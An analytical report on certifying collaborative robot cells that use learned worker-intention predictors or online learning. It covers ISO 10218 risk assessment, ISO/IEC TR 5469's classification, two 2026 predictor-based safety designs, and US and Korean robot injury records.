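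For validation, the integrator then measures the force on a trapped hand at each of the four delivery points and on the chest at one point along the path. The five measurements take 52 minutes each, or 4 hours and 20 minutes in total. The integrator also checks the stopping distance, acts out the foreseeable misuse and records the checksum.

### The same bench with a frozen predictor

Suppose a frozen model now decides which part the robot brings next, and when, while the paths, delivery points and grips stay the same. Four parts can arrive in 24 orders, but the robot still uses only four paths, so the five contact measurements remain valid.

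Adaptation changes the timing of deliveries. The guide word "early" identifies a new deviation in which the shaft arrives while the worker's fingers are still on the bearing, and "other than" identifies one in which the cover arrives when the worker expected the shaft. The speed limits already allow for these deviations because they are based on the assumption that a hand could be under the part at any delivery.

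The risk assessment needs a few additions for a robot that adapts. The limits of use now include the conditions for which the developers trained the model, such as the lighting, the camera's position and the range of workers in the recordings. The list of tasks now includes cleaning the camera and installing a new version of the model. A new kind of misuse is also possible, since a worker who discovers that the robot brings the shaft when they turn towards the torque wrench may start faking the turn to save time.

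The assessment becomes much harder to defend if the integrator uses the model's accuracy to justify a lower risk score. An integrator might drop the slow final 5 cm on the grounds that the model predicts when the worker's hand is out of the way. If experts then lowered the likelihood from 5 to 1, the score would be 8 × 1 = 8, which is "low". But prediction doesn't make a crushed hand less serious, so the severity is still 8 and the method's special rule raises the hazard back to "increased".

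The rule comes from Hamrikova and colleagues, not ISO, and a company might reasonably object that it ignores a real reduction in risk. The rule seems right in this case, because the estimate of likelihood would rest on accuracy figures from recordings, while the severity follows from the arm's mass and speed, which anyone can measure.

For validation, the integrator can replay recordings through the model and compare its outputs with those from earlier tests. Checksums, which ISO 10218 requires for safety settings, would also reveal a change to the model file. In a more important test, the integrator bypasses the model and sends the safety layer commands that the model might send if it were badly wrong, such as a full-speed move towards a dummy hand on the bench, then checks that the arm still slows down.

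When a frozen model plans its own paths, the integrator can no longer list the contacts one by one and has to assess everything the safety layer would let the arm do.

### The same bench with online learning

A robot that learns from pushes can change its paths, delivery points and timing after sign-off. Several entries in the assessment then have no fixed value, but the integrator can often state a bound instead.

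| Entry | Why the integrator can't complete it | What can replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path and delivery point | Workers' corrections will move them | A permitted space, with a small delivery zone inside it |
| Speed along the path | The robot may learn a different speed | At most 0.58 m/s, and 0.08 m/s in the delivery zone |
| Order and timing | They will follow each worker's habits | Bounds that protect the worker at any moment |
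| Likelihood of contact | Nobody has observed the future behaviour | The highest score, 10 |
| Accuracy of predictions | The tested model will soon be out of date | Nothing, so the assessment gives it no credit |
| Ways of misusing the learning | Workers will find new ones | A list of what a push can never change |

If the integrator assumes the highest likelihood, a score stays within the "moderate" band (no higher than 25) only if the severity is no higher than 2. At the gearbox bench, a hand trapped at 0.08 m/s meets this condition with a score of 20. The integrator therefore doesn't need to know how often the robot will touch someone, provided that no contact the bounds allow can do more than graze the skin.

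The integrator measures the worst points in the zone, starting with those closest to the base of the arm, instead of four known delivery points. The zone should be small because the arm moves very slowly inside it. If the zone extended 20 cm above the bench instead of 5 cm, the final descent would take 2.5 s instead of about 0.6 s.

The 2025 edition already describes most of the functions needed to enforce such bounds. Software limits confine the arm to a space, speed monitoring holds it below a set speed, and a further function limits its stopping distance. Dynamic limiting can change the permitted space during operation. These functions act on the arm's actual motion, so they work the same way whether a programmer or a learning algorithm chose that motion, although ISO presumably had ordinary programs in mind. They can't ensure that the robot holds the shaft with its blunt end forwards,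 so the design of the gripper has to do that.

Teaching fits the standard less well. ISO 10218 sets separate safety restrictions for manual and automatic operation. The optional high-speed manual mode is only for checking a program, and the person checking it must hold an enabling switch. A robot that learns from pushes acquires new behaviour in automatic mode and uses it immediately, without a checking stage. The protection against unauthorised changes doesn't help much, because a passer-by can lean on the arm without a password. The integrator has to assume that anyone within reach can alter the learned parameters.

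Bounds can't replace every entry in the risk assessment. Risk estimation under ISO 12100 includes how well a person could avoid the harm, which depends partly on whether they know what the robot will do next. If the day shift has taught the robot to deliver from the left, the night shift may not expect it. Mental strain is another gap, because a force limit has little bearing on how stressful it is to work beside an arm that keeps changing its behavior. Hamrikova and colleagues conclude that standards and research cover mechanical safety fairly well, while work on psychological and cognitive effects is largely experimental and has no common method.

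### Whether a parameter update is a change to the application

ISO 10218:2025 appears to have no requirements specific to machine learning. Hartmann and colleagues compare both parts with the 2011 edition chapter by chapter and report no such requirements. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists seven main changes to Part 1, including cybersecurity and the robot classes, and learning is not among them. An integrator may therefore use a robot that learns, but has to work out how to assess it using rules written for machines in general.

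The comparison by Hartmann and colleagues also mentions no threshold for how large a change must be to require a repeat assessment. The closest thing to a trigger is the list of 22 task types, which includes changes to the application and software integration. Integrators therefore have to consider in advance how people will make such changes and what could go wrong.

There is a good argument that an update to learned parameters is a change to the application. The application includes the task program by definition, and at the gearbox bench the learned weights determine where the arm goes, as a task program normally would. But one could also argue that the program is the same and only its data has changed. For example, a camera-guided robot picks up each part from a slightly different place, and nobody reassesses the cell each time.

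The comparison with the camera holds only because the assessor knew how far the parts could shift. This suggests that a practical test is whether the update could make anything in the assessment false.

| Change | What could become untrue | Reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned weights change within enforced bounds | Nothing about contact or distance | Keep a record |
| The supplier replaces a frozen model | Conditions of use, expected errors | Repeat the replay tests and check that the bounds still hold |
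| Someone widens a bound | Hazards, severity | Reassess and measure the new worst contacts |
| The cell gets a new gripper or part | Contact area, mass, stopping distance | Reassess and measure |
| The camera moves | Conditions of use, and the separation distance if the safety layer uses the camera | Recalibrate, and reassess if the safety layer depends on it |

Under this test, a parameter update doesn't need a new assessment if the original assessment treated the bounds as the limits of use and the safety layer enforces all of them. If any relevant quantity is unbounded, every update that could affect it needs a new assessment.

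Slow drift is easy to miss. Suppose the integrator assumed at least 10 cm of clearance between the shaft and a fixture, so that a hand couldn't be trapped there, but never set this as a limit in the safety layer. The clearance starts at 12 cm, and the robot's path moves 1 mm closer each shift. No single update seems worth reporting, yet the clearance falls to the assumed minimum after 20 shifts and to 2 cm after 100. Anyone monitoring a learning robot should compare its current behaviour with the behaviour the integrator assessed, not with the previous day's.

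Hartmann and colleagues expect the 2025 edition to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and a company that has paid for one risk assessment has little incentive to decide that behavior the robot has learned requires another.

### Practice in the United States

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade body that develops the US robot safety standard, published ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 in October 2025. Its first two parts adopt ISO 10218 as a national standard. Part 3, which A3 published later, sets requirements for users. According to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, experts from the US and Canada developed it because ISO standards don't address users. User requirements matter for online learning because the user is usually the only party on site when the robot's behaviour changes. Where only the ISO text applies,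 the integrator has to use the handbook to give the user the bounds and the instructions for checking them.

R15.06 is voluntary, but Maren Roush, A3's standards manager for robotics, links it to the General Duty Clause, under which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can hold employers responsible for keeping workplaces free from recognised hazards. After an accident with a robot that had learned to come too close, much would probably depend on whether the employer should have recognised that hazard. A written assessment that set bounds for the robot, and records showing that the robot stayed within them, would be far better evidence than a report on the model's accuracy.

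A3 presents the new edition as suitable for AI. In the announcement, Carole Franklin, A3's director of robotics standards, calls it "a roadmap for safety in the era of intelligent automation". Roush said more specifically, in an October 2025 interview with Mehta (2025) in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, that R15.06 can also be used for AI-driven robot systems because it requires risk assessment.

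Her reasoning holds for a robot whose behaviour stays within limits that a safety layer enforces. It is less convincing when safety depends on the model's predictions, because integrators may have to assess that risk without any way to estimate it. An integrator could follow every step of ISO 12100 and still have no defensible figure for how often the model will misread a worker after another month of adapting.

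## Can a learned predictor be certified? Two designs from 2026

Functional safety is the discipline of making sure that a protective function works when needed. It uses different approaches for hardware and software, and neither suits a trained model well.

Hardware parts such as relays and memory chips fail at random, and engineers estimate how often from experience with many identical parts. A software fault is there from the day the program ships and appears whenever the same conditions recur, so assessors judge how the developers worked instead of giving the program a failure rate. They check whether the developers wrote down what the program must do, traced each requirement into the code, and reviewed and tested the result.

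The hardware failure rate doesn't count wrong predictions, which a model can make even when the processor is working correctly. Judging the development process doesn't help much either, for reasons given in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The training data take the place of a written specification, so reviewers have no list of requirements to check the model against. Developers can't deal with one hazard at a time, because adding recordings of crouching workers may also change how the model handles ordinary reaches. Tests based on a program's structure are much less useful for a neural network, whose structure has little to do with that of the task.

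A wrong prediction could count as a systematic failure, since the same input produces it every time, and TR 5469 extends the measures against systematic failures to cover AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the car industry's ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 adds a separate category, "functional insufficiencies" in systems with complex sensors. For example, a camera system can work exactly as designed and still not be good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI and works alongside both standards. Machine builders have less guidance. A 2022 technical report on machine learning in machinery from the European standards body CEN excludes safety systems that use AI, including safety sensors.

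### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 gives an example classification with two scales. One, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the gearbox bench | Learning during use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety-related system | Predicts where the worker will be and sets how close the arm may come | No |
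| A2 | Works within that system without making its decisions | Checks the safety camera for a dirty lens | No |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers during development only | Drafts the safety rules | No |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Plans movements that make the safety layer stop the arm more often | No |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | Chooses the next part, behind enforced limits | Yes |

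The other scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. A single product can span several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. At level D the class doesn't matter, because the protection comes from conventional measures.

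The boundary between C and D matters most for a robot that keeps learning. TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and most planners do that. A robot that learns to deliver earlier will bring the arm near the worker's hands more often, and the safety layer will have to stop it more often. On a literal reading, this puts the planner at level C, where the table rules out learning during use. The integrator's best argument for level D is that the safety layer has to work however often it is needed. The bounds for the gearbox bench already assume the highest likelihood of contact, so extra demands don't change the assessment. That argument seems fair, but TR 5469 doesn't settle the matter.

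TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers without setting requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to set them. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because existing functional safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The new specification will have three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. Developers are to use the requirements alongside the existing standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

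The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as under development. That paper also notes that level D is attractive because the model can keep updating itself. An integrator who wants to put a predictor inside a safety function in late 2026 therefore has a classification to work with, but no finished set of requirements to meet.

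### Three million hours without a failure

If nobody can judge a model by how its developers built it, they can try to judge it by its record. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then exp(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper end of PL d, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that it would happen only 5% of the time at that rate:

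exp(−T / 1,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 million hours

One cell running a single shift would need about 1,500 years, and 1,000 cells would need a year and a half. If one dangerous failure occurs, the required total rises to 4.7 million hours. PL e would require 30 million hours without a failure.

These hours count as evidence only for the model version that was running. If the robot at the gearbox bench updates its model once a week, each version runs for only 40 hours. Forty hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one per 13 hours, a bound 75,000 times too weak. A robot that updates during every push gathers almost no evidence about any version.

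A defender of online learning could reply that we should test the learning process itself. If 1,000 cells each learn from their own workers and together run for three million hours without a dangerous failure, that is evidence about the safety of cells that learn this way. This argument is partly convincing, but it holds only if future workers teach their robots much as past workers did. The result is also an average, which could hide one cell that has learned something bad. And observing 1,000 cells for a year and a half doesn't show what a robot will have learned after five years.

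The evidence for a frozen model can still become outdated. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to determine how close an operator may come. If someone later increases the machine's speed, the sensor readings look the same, but the distance the model treats as safe is now wrong.

Developers can test each new version of a model by replaying old recordings through it. This avoids waiting years for new data, and a failure in a replay hurts nobody. But the people in the recordings were responding to what was in front of them at the time. Once an update changes the robot's movements, the recorded reactions may no longer match how people would respond.

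### From camera images to a margin of error

In April 2026, Thumm and colleagues presented a pipeline that puts a frozen predictor inside the safety function and uses recordings and simulation in place of millions of hours.

Two cameras film the worker. A neural network called YOLO26 finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software combines the two views into three-dimensional positions and includes the uncertainty in the calculation, so a wrist half hidden behind the gearbox housing should get a wider margin than one in plain view. A second network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds) and predicts the next ten (0.4 s). The arm in the example cell also takes 0.4 s to react and stop.

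The predictions are only moderately good. Given accurate starting poses, the network misplaces a joint by an average of 6.9 cm when predicting 0.4 s ahead, compared with 8.8 cm if the person is assumed to stay still. For protection, the average matters less than the largest error the robot has to allow for, and Thumm and colleagues use conformal prediction to set that allowance.

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin around its next prediction. The team runs the predictor on calibration recordings that it kept out of training and gives each prediction a score:

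score = distance between predicted and actual position / uncertainty the network reported

It then sorts the scores and picks one that is higher than nearly all the others. With 9,999 calibration examples and a target of 99%, this is the 9,900th smallest. Suppose that score is 4. If the network outputs an uncertainty of 2 cm for the worker's wrist, the robot draws a sphere with a radius of 8 cm around the predicted position. An uncertainty of 5 cm gives a radius of 20 cm. The same calculation gives a sphere for every joint at every predicted moment.

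The method guarantees that a new position will fall inside its sphere at least 99% of the time, however poor the network is, though a poor network produces large spheres. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new example and the calibration examples were equally likely to appear in any order. The new score is then equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has only a 1% chance of being among the top 1%.

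This assumption fails if a worker crouches under the bench and nobody did so in the calibration recordings. It also fails after an online update, because the scores describe the old model's errors. The team would have to recalibrate after each update, which takes at least 9,999 examples for the 99.99% target that Thumm and colleagues chose.

The guarantee is also an average over all movements. If 2% of the movements at a bench are crouches, the spheres could contain only 60% of the crouching positions and 99.8% of the rest, and the overall figure would still be 99%.

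### The shield's check before every movement

The spheres go to SARA shield, a safety layer that Thumm and Althoff developed earlier. It never lets the arm start a movement without a proven way to stop. In every control cycle, the shield plans the next small step of the robot's intended movement, followed by an emergency stop. It calculates the space each link of the arm would sweep through before coming to a standstill, and the space each part of the worker's body could occupy in that time. The arm carries out the step only if the two don't overlap. Otherwise, it continues with the last approved plan, which already ends in a stop.

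The robot starts at a standstill and every approved step includes its own stop, so the arm can always stop safely as long as the calculated spaces are correct. SARA shield normally calculates the space the worker could occupy from a fixed top speed, such as the 2.0 m/s in ISO 13855. Thumm and colleagues use the conformal spheres instead, and apply the fixed speed only to cover the short gaps between predicted moments.

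### How missed predictions relate to PL d

At ten predictions a second, a miss rate of 1% means 360 misses an hour. Few of these are dangerous, so this number can't be compared directly with the target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For example, the worker's left elbow may be 1 cm outside its sphere but on the side away from the robot, or the robot's arm may be at the parts tray. A miss can injure the worker only if the body part that left its sphere meets the robot's arm on a path the shield has just approved.

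Thumm and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × chance that a prediction fails × chance that a failed prediction leads to contact

The shield makes a check every 4 ms, or 900,000 an hour. A prediction fails if any joint leaves its sphere at any of the ten moments, and based on tests on recordings, the chance of this is at most 1.3%. To estimate how often a failed prediction would lead to contact, the team took the failed predictions and placed the person at random positions around a simulated robot that was picking up and putting down objects. The arm touched the person in four of 265 billion placements. Allowing for luck, the chance of contact after a failed prediction is at most about 8 in 100 billion. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside PL d, and Thumm and colleagues report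 this limit with 99.999% confidence. Reaching that confidence by observation alone would take 11.5 million failure-free hours.

They ran the same calculation for three other ways of drawing the spheres.

| Method | Median volume | Contacts in simulation | Upper bound, dangerous failures per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed top speed of 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Conformal, separate margin for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 0.95 |
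| Conformal, one margin for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 0.019 |
| The network's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 16,100 |

The last row supports calibration, because trusting the network's own uncertainty estimate would allow up to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The main method shrinks the space around the worker to less than a seventh of what the fixed speed requires, equivalent to reducing a sphere's radius from 0.55 to 0.28 m. The version with a single margin beats the fixed speed on median volume and the failure bound, but in difficult cases its spheres are about twice as large as the fixed speed's, so the arm would stop for little reason.

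The figure for PL d is weaker than its confidence level suggests. The test recordings, from a public dataset called Human3.6M, show one person, and the calibration data come from half the recordings of one other person. The 99.999% accounts only for chance within these recordings, not for how differently the next worker might move. Even in these tests, the miss rate for single positions was 1.6 in 10,000, above the target of 1 in 10,000. The tests also excluded all movements faster than 2.0 m/s to compare the methods fairly, and those might well include a lunge after a falling retaining ring.

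The random placements matter just as much, because they put the person anywhere within 10 m of the robot and so in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A worker at the gearbox bench might be in its path for half of every hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound rises to about 12 dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many even for PL b.

The pipeline also has a monitor that checks for unfamiliar input. When an image looks unlike the training data, the robot replaces the measured pose with the one it had predicted a moment earlier. Otherwise, a single bad frame would leave the robot without a valid prediction for two seconds. The monitor did well in a test of separating people from photographs of tigers, but it caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. The others came from input that looked normal, much as a reach for a dropped screw can look like a reach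 for bin A.

Thumm and colleagues describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, self-checks, and measures against software faults and against redundant parts failing together. Their pipeline is a single chain with no backup, so it can't by itself meet Category 3, which requires the safety function to survive any single fault. The bound covers only prediction errors and leaves just 0.05 failures per million hours for the cameras, computer and brakes. The software handles one person at a time. Its median processing time is 66 ms on a PC with a top-end graphics card, but it has no guaranteed maximum.

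In trials with a real Franka arm and a depth camera, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. This shows that the parts work together, but a handful of successful stops provides almost no evidence about a failure rate of one per million hours.

### A language model that drafts the safety rule

Redundancy is the main concern of Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, also from April. In spite of the title, no language model controls the robot. It works only at the design stage, where the team instructs it to act as a senior functional safety expert and to extract requirements from ISO 13849-1. The result is a rule that engineers are supposed to verify before ordinary software applies it:

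distance ≥ maximum relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

A neural network finds people in the camera image, and the software converts their positions into distances from the robot. The arm runs at full speed when people are far away, slows when they approach and stops when they get too close.

The verification matters because the rule leaves out the distance a worker can walk while the arm is braking. The longest signal delay the team measured, from camera to stop command, was 58 ms. In the example cell, where worker and arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, the rule gives 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.38 m, compared with 1.04 m under ISO/TS 15066. The omitted walking distance, 0.48 m, makes up most of the difference. Someone who kept walking towards the arm would meet it 0.15 s after crossing the boundary, with the arm still moving at about 0.69 m/s, above the 0.58 m/s limit for the chest.

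An engineer can find that gap with a few lines of arithmetic, and this is the best argument for using a language model at the design stage. The model produces a formula that people can read, check and correct, and the formula doesn't change after that. Under TR 5469, this use of a language model is level B, but the network that finds people is level A1, because the arm won't stop for a worker the network fails to see.

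Huang and colleagues run the protection on two inexpensive RK3588 processors. Each has its own memory and power supply and makes its own decision from the images. The processors exchange regular signals to show that they are working, and each measures the other's voltage. The team then caused faults on purpose:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI accelerator hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
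| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Regular signal stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

While one processor restarts, the other keeps monitoring, so a single fault shouldn't end the protection. The restart takes 40 seconds, during which the cell has no backup. The system deliberately waits two seconds before reporting a sensor fault, to avoid false alarms, but the example arm travels 2 m in that time. The design therefore depends on the other processor still receiving good sensor data.

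The 58 ms is the longest delay in 10,000 cycles, or about six minutes of operation. By the same statistics as before, up to 3 cycles in 10,000 could still be slower, or about 30 an hour. That is tolerable because the software commands an emergency stop whenever a cycle exceeds its time limit, and the robot then has to be restarted.

No such check exists for a person the network misses. Both processors run the same kind of detection, so both may miss a worker in an unusual posture. Huang and colleagues measured delays and hardware faults, but they don't report how often the network misses someone or calculate a rate of dangerous failures. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different training data, sensors or development teams, but two matching processors provide little diversity.

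The design is relevant to intention inference because its definition of safety includes behaviour. Besides monitoring distances, the system is meant to recognise objects that don't belong in the cell and movements that suggest danger, such as a fall or an erratic approach to the robot. Huang and colleagues tested both abilities on public video datasets. They report the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random abnormal example as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Behaviour recognition averaged 0.75, ranging from 0.64 to 0.87. Object recognition averaged 0.68 but scored 0.45 on one dataset, worse than guessing.

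An AUC of 0.75 means that the model ranks one pair in four the wrong way round, which is far too unreliable for deciding when an arm may move faster. Even as an extra alarm, if it checked once a second and gave a false alarm in 1% of checks, it would stop the robot needlessly 36 times an hour. These functions ran on a separate workstation and had no part in the live protection. Huang and colleagues present them as a feasibility study, and the whole system as a practical path towards Category 3 and PL d. They do not claim certification, but the paper's full title calls the architecture "ISO-compliant", which goes further than their evidence.

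### Inference outside or inside the safety function

The consequences of a prediction error depend on whether the model only plans deliveries or also sets the protective distance. Suppose again that a model at the gearbox bench wrongly predicts about twice per eight-hour shift that the worker is leaving. If the model only plans deliveries, the safety layer stops the arm for 5 s each time, and the arm loses about 10 s a shift. If the model also sets the protective distance, an error can lead to harmful contact. At one error every four hours, fewer than 1 in 250,000 errors may do so if the rate of dangerous failures is to stay below one per million hours.

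Keeping inference outside the safety case lets the integrator build that case from parts with known failure rates, as Ding and colleagues did when they left out their robot's laser sensor. The supplier can improve the model every month, or let it learn from each worker, without anyone having to collect another three million hours. The safety case also holds when the model makes mistakes that no one anticipated, because it doesn't depend on the model being right.

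This slows the robot. At a gap of 0.40 m, the fixed walking speed limits the example arm to 0.15 m/s, no matter how high a probability the model assigns to the worker having turned away. TR 5469 acknowledges that if simple limits restrict a learned component too much, it ends up behaving like the limiter and adding it serves no purpose.

This loss is one reason to put inference inside the safety function, but a better one is that the fixed speed is also a very simple prediction about the worker. It is wrong about anyone who runs or falls, and people don't usually ask for its failure rate. When Thumm and colleagues subjected both to the same test, one of their learned versions typically took up less space than the fixed speed, and its bound on dangerous failures was lower. Camera-based protection also needs a trained network just to find the worker, as both 2026 designs show. Once that network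 is inside the safety function, designers can no longer ban learned models there and can only choose how much to let them decide.

This argument is good enough to justify more work on frozen predictors. It doesn't extend to online learning, because the evidence it relies on comes from a model that stayed the same throughout. The fixed speed also has an advantage that the simulation doesn't capture. Its assumption fits in one sentence and fails in ways that a safety engineer can list, whereas a network may also fail because the afternoon sun reaches the bench. (European law has its own definition of a "safety component", which may matter for a model in this position.)

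In a more modest design, the model can add protection but never remove any. If the model detects a fall, the arm stops early, and if it misses one, the worker still has the normal distance from the arm. TR 5469 allows for such uses at level C, where the AI clearly reduces risk further and its failure isn't critical. The design doesn't let the robot work faster, so production managers have less reason to want it than safety engineers do.

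Redundancy is hard to achieve for a predictor meant to make the arm faster. Category 3 requires protection that survives a single fault, which in practice usually means a second channel able to stop the arm. If that channel uses the fixed walking speed, it will stop the arm at the old distance and cancel the benefit of the prediction. If it uses another learned model, the two must not make the same mistakes. Two models that each fail on 1% of predictions would fail together on only 0.01% if their errors were unrelated, but a worker crouching under the bench could easily cause both to fail.

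## What injury records show

Researchers in the United States and Korea have catalogued more than a thousand injuries linked to workplace robots. Their published figures include no identified case in which the robot was predicting a worker's actions or learning from the worker, and no reliable count of cobot injuries. The records are more useful for conventional robots, which have mostly hurt people during repairs, set-up or interruptions to normal work.

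### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

Four studies cover different kinds of harm. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the severe injury reports that US employers send to OSHA. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, used insurance claims from one state. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, used the Korean government's accident statistics and investigation reports.

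| Records | Period | Cases | Type of robot | Most common harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | Caught in or crushed by machinery (25) |
| Severe US accidents | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Finger amputations, fractures |
| Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear | Contact with objects or equipment (623) |
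| Korean accidents | 2009–2019 | 369 | Industrial robots, no further breakdown | Caught or crushed (191), collision (134) |

Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. In 85% of claims, the worker needed only medical care or at most seven days off. The "robot-related" label is broad and includes 222 claims for strains and similar injuries, for example from loading parts into a robot cell, and 114 for falls, slips and trips.

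Layne found maintenance in 24 of the 41 descriptions of fatal cases. Seventeen of those gave the type of maintenance, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of cases mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, which probably explains part of the rise.

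In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but Lee and colleagues describe these as also occurring during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly started.

This pattern is a problem for intention models. At the gearbox bench, the worker leaves the routine when a bearing jams or a tray tips over, and a model trained on normal assembly is least likely to have training data for such events. Its accuracy during normal work is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when robots have tended to hurt people. The pattern won't carry over to cobots unchanged, though, because people are mostly within reach of a conventional robot only when they go inside its fence to fix something, whereas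 a person working beside a cobot is within reach all day.

In the Korean figures, hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, with 113 cases, but the head and face came second with 90. This matters for contact limits because the speed limits for the gearbox bench depend on the worker's head staying out of reach, and someone bending down to free a jammed part could easily bring their head within reach.

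Lee and colleagues attribute 237 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. The behaviour was mostly entering a dangerous place (148 cases) or "excessive action or movement" (63). They trace this behaviour to haste, fatigue and heavy workloads, which is plausible but is their interpretation of the reports. Classifying movement as "excessive" also depends on knowing how much movement would have been right.

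Deaths have continued since 2017, when Layne's data ends. In OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, the 20 entries for the keyword "Robot" from January 2019 to February 2024 include nine deaths, one of them from natural causes. In one, in September 2022, a spot welding robot crushed an employee. The search also returned cases of doubtful relevance, such as that of a worker who lost a finger while taking a tyre off a rim.

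### How many of these robots were cobots

Layne writes that most of the fatal accidents appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Cobots could still have caused some of them, because eleven descriptions did not give the type of robot, and Layne had to withhold the types in another 13 because confidentiality rules barred publishing such small numbers. The Korean study has no separate figures for cobots.

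The Ohio study appears to include a figure for collaborative robots, and taken at face value, it is alarming. Suresh and colleagues classify 815 claims, or 76%, as collaborative, and their abstract describes these as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications".

I would not read that figure as a count of cobots.

The claim files describe each accident in one to three sentences. The team counted work such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative, although conventional robots do all of these too. Only 336 of the 1,076 descriptions made clear that the robot had no cage, so at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims lack even that evidence. Manufacturing claims also fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, while cobots were becoming more common. "Collaborative" here probably means that a person was working with a robot in some way.

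The number of recorded accidents with cobots is unknown. None can be identified as involving a robot that predicts workers' intentions or adapts to them, but this is little evidence that such robots are safe, because so few are used outside the laboratory.

### Accidents in which the robot moved unexpectedly

Investigations of single accidents contain details that the statistics lack. In December 2015, a driverless forklift at a water bottling plant in Washington State sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected something in its path. These vehicles stop for an obstruction and restart on their own once it is gone, so the manufacturer told users to press the emergency stop before clearing it.

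According to Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator pulled a piece of plastic off a vehicle's forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. The vehicle resumed work, and the forks came down and crushed him.

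Investigators knew the forklift's restart rule and the manufacturer's instruction, but they had to reconstruct the man's position and actions, and nobody can know whether he thought the forklift would stay still. Torn strips of plastic wrapping often obstructed the sensors, according to the Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018). Clearing the sensors may have come to feel routine, though that is a guess.

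By this account, the forklift worked as designed. It treated a clear sensor as a sign that nobody was in danger, and a cobot that restarts automatically when its protective zone is empty relies on the same assumption. An intention model could make the problem worse if it predicted that the worker had finished and restarted the arm early. Requiring the worker to press a restart button from a place with a full view of the cell would remove that danger but would mean more waiting.

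The trade magazine ISHN describes an accident in a meat packing plant, where a 23-year-old operator was watching a technician repair a conveyor and apparently stepped onto it for a better view. His foot tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform came down and crushed his skull. The conveyor was off, but the sensor and platform still had power because nobody had locked out the whole system by cutting all its power and securing the switches so that no one could turn it back on. Presumably the controller responded to his foot as it would to whatever normally trips the sensor, since a simple light sensor can't tell the two apart.

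The best-known recent case is a death at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, in November 2023. A technician was checking whether a robot worked properly when it pressed him against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times (2023) carried an early report that the robot had apparently failed to tell him from a box of peppers, but police rejected this the next day. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an official says the man approached the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it.

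If the police were right, the robot correctly detected a box but had no way to take the man into account, so a better box detector would not have saved him. The investigation was still open then, and Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault.

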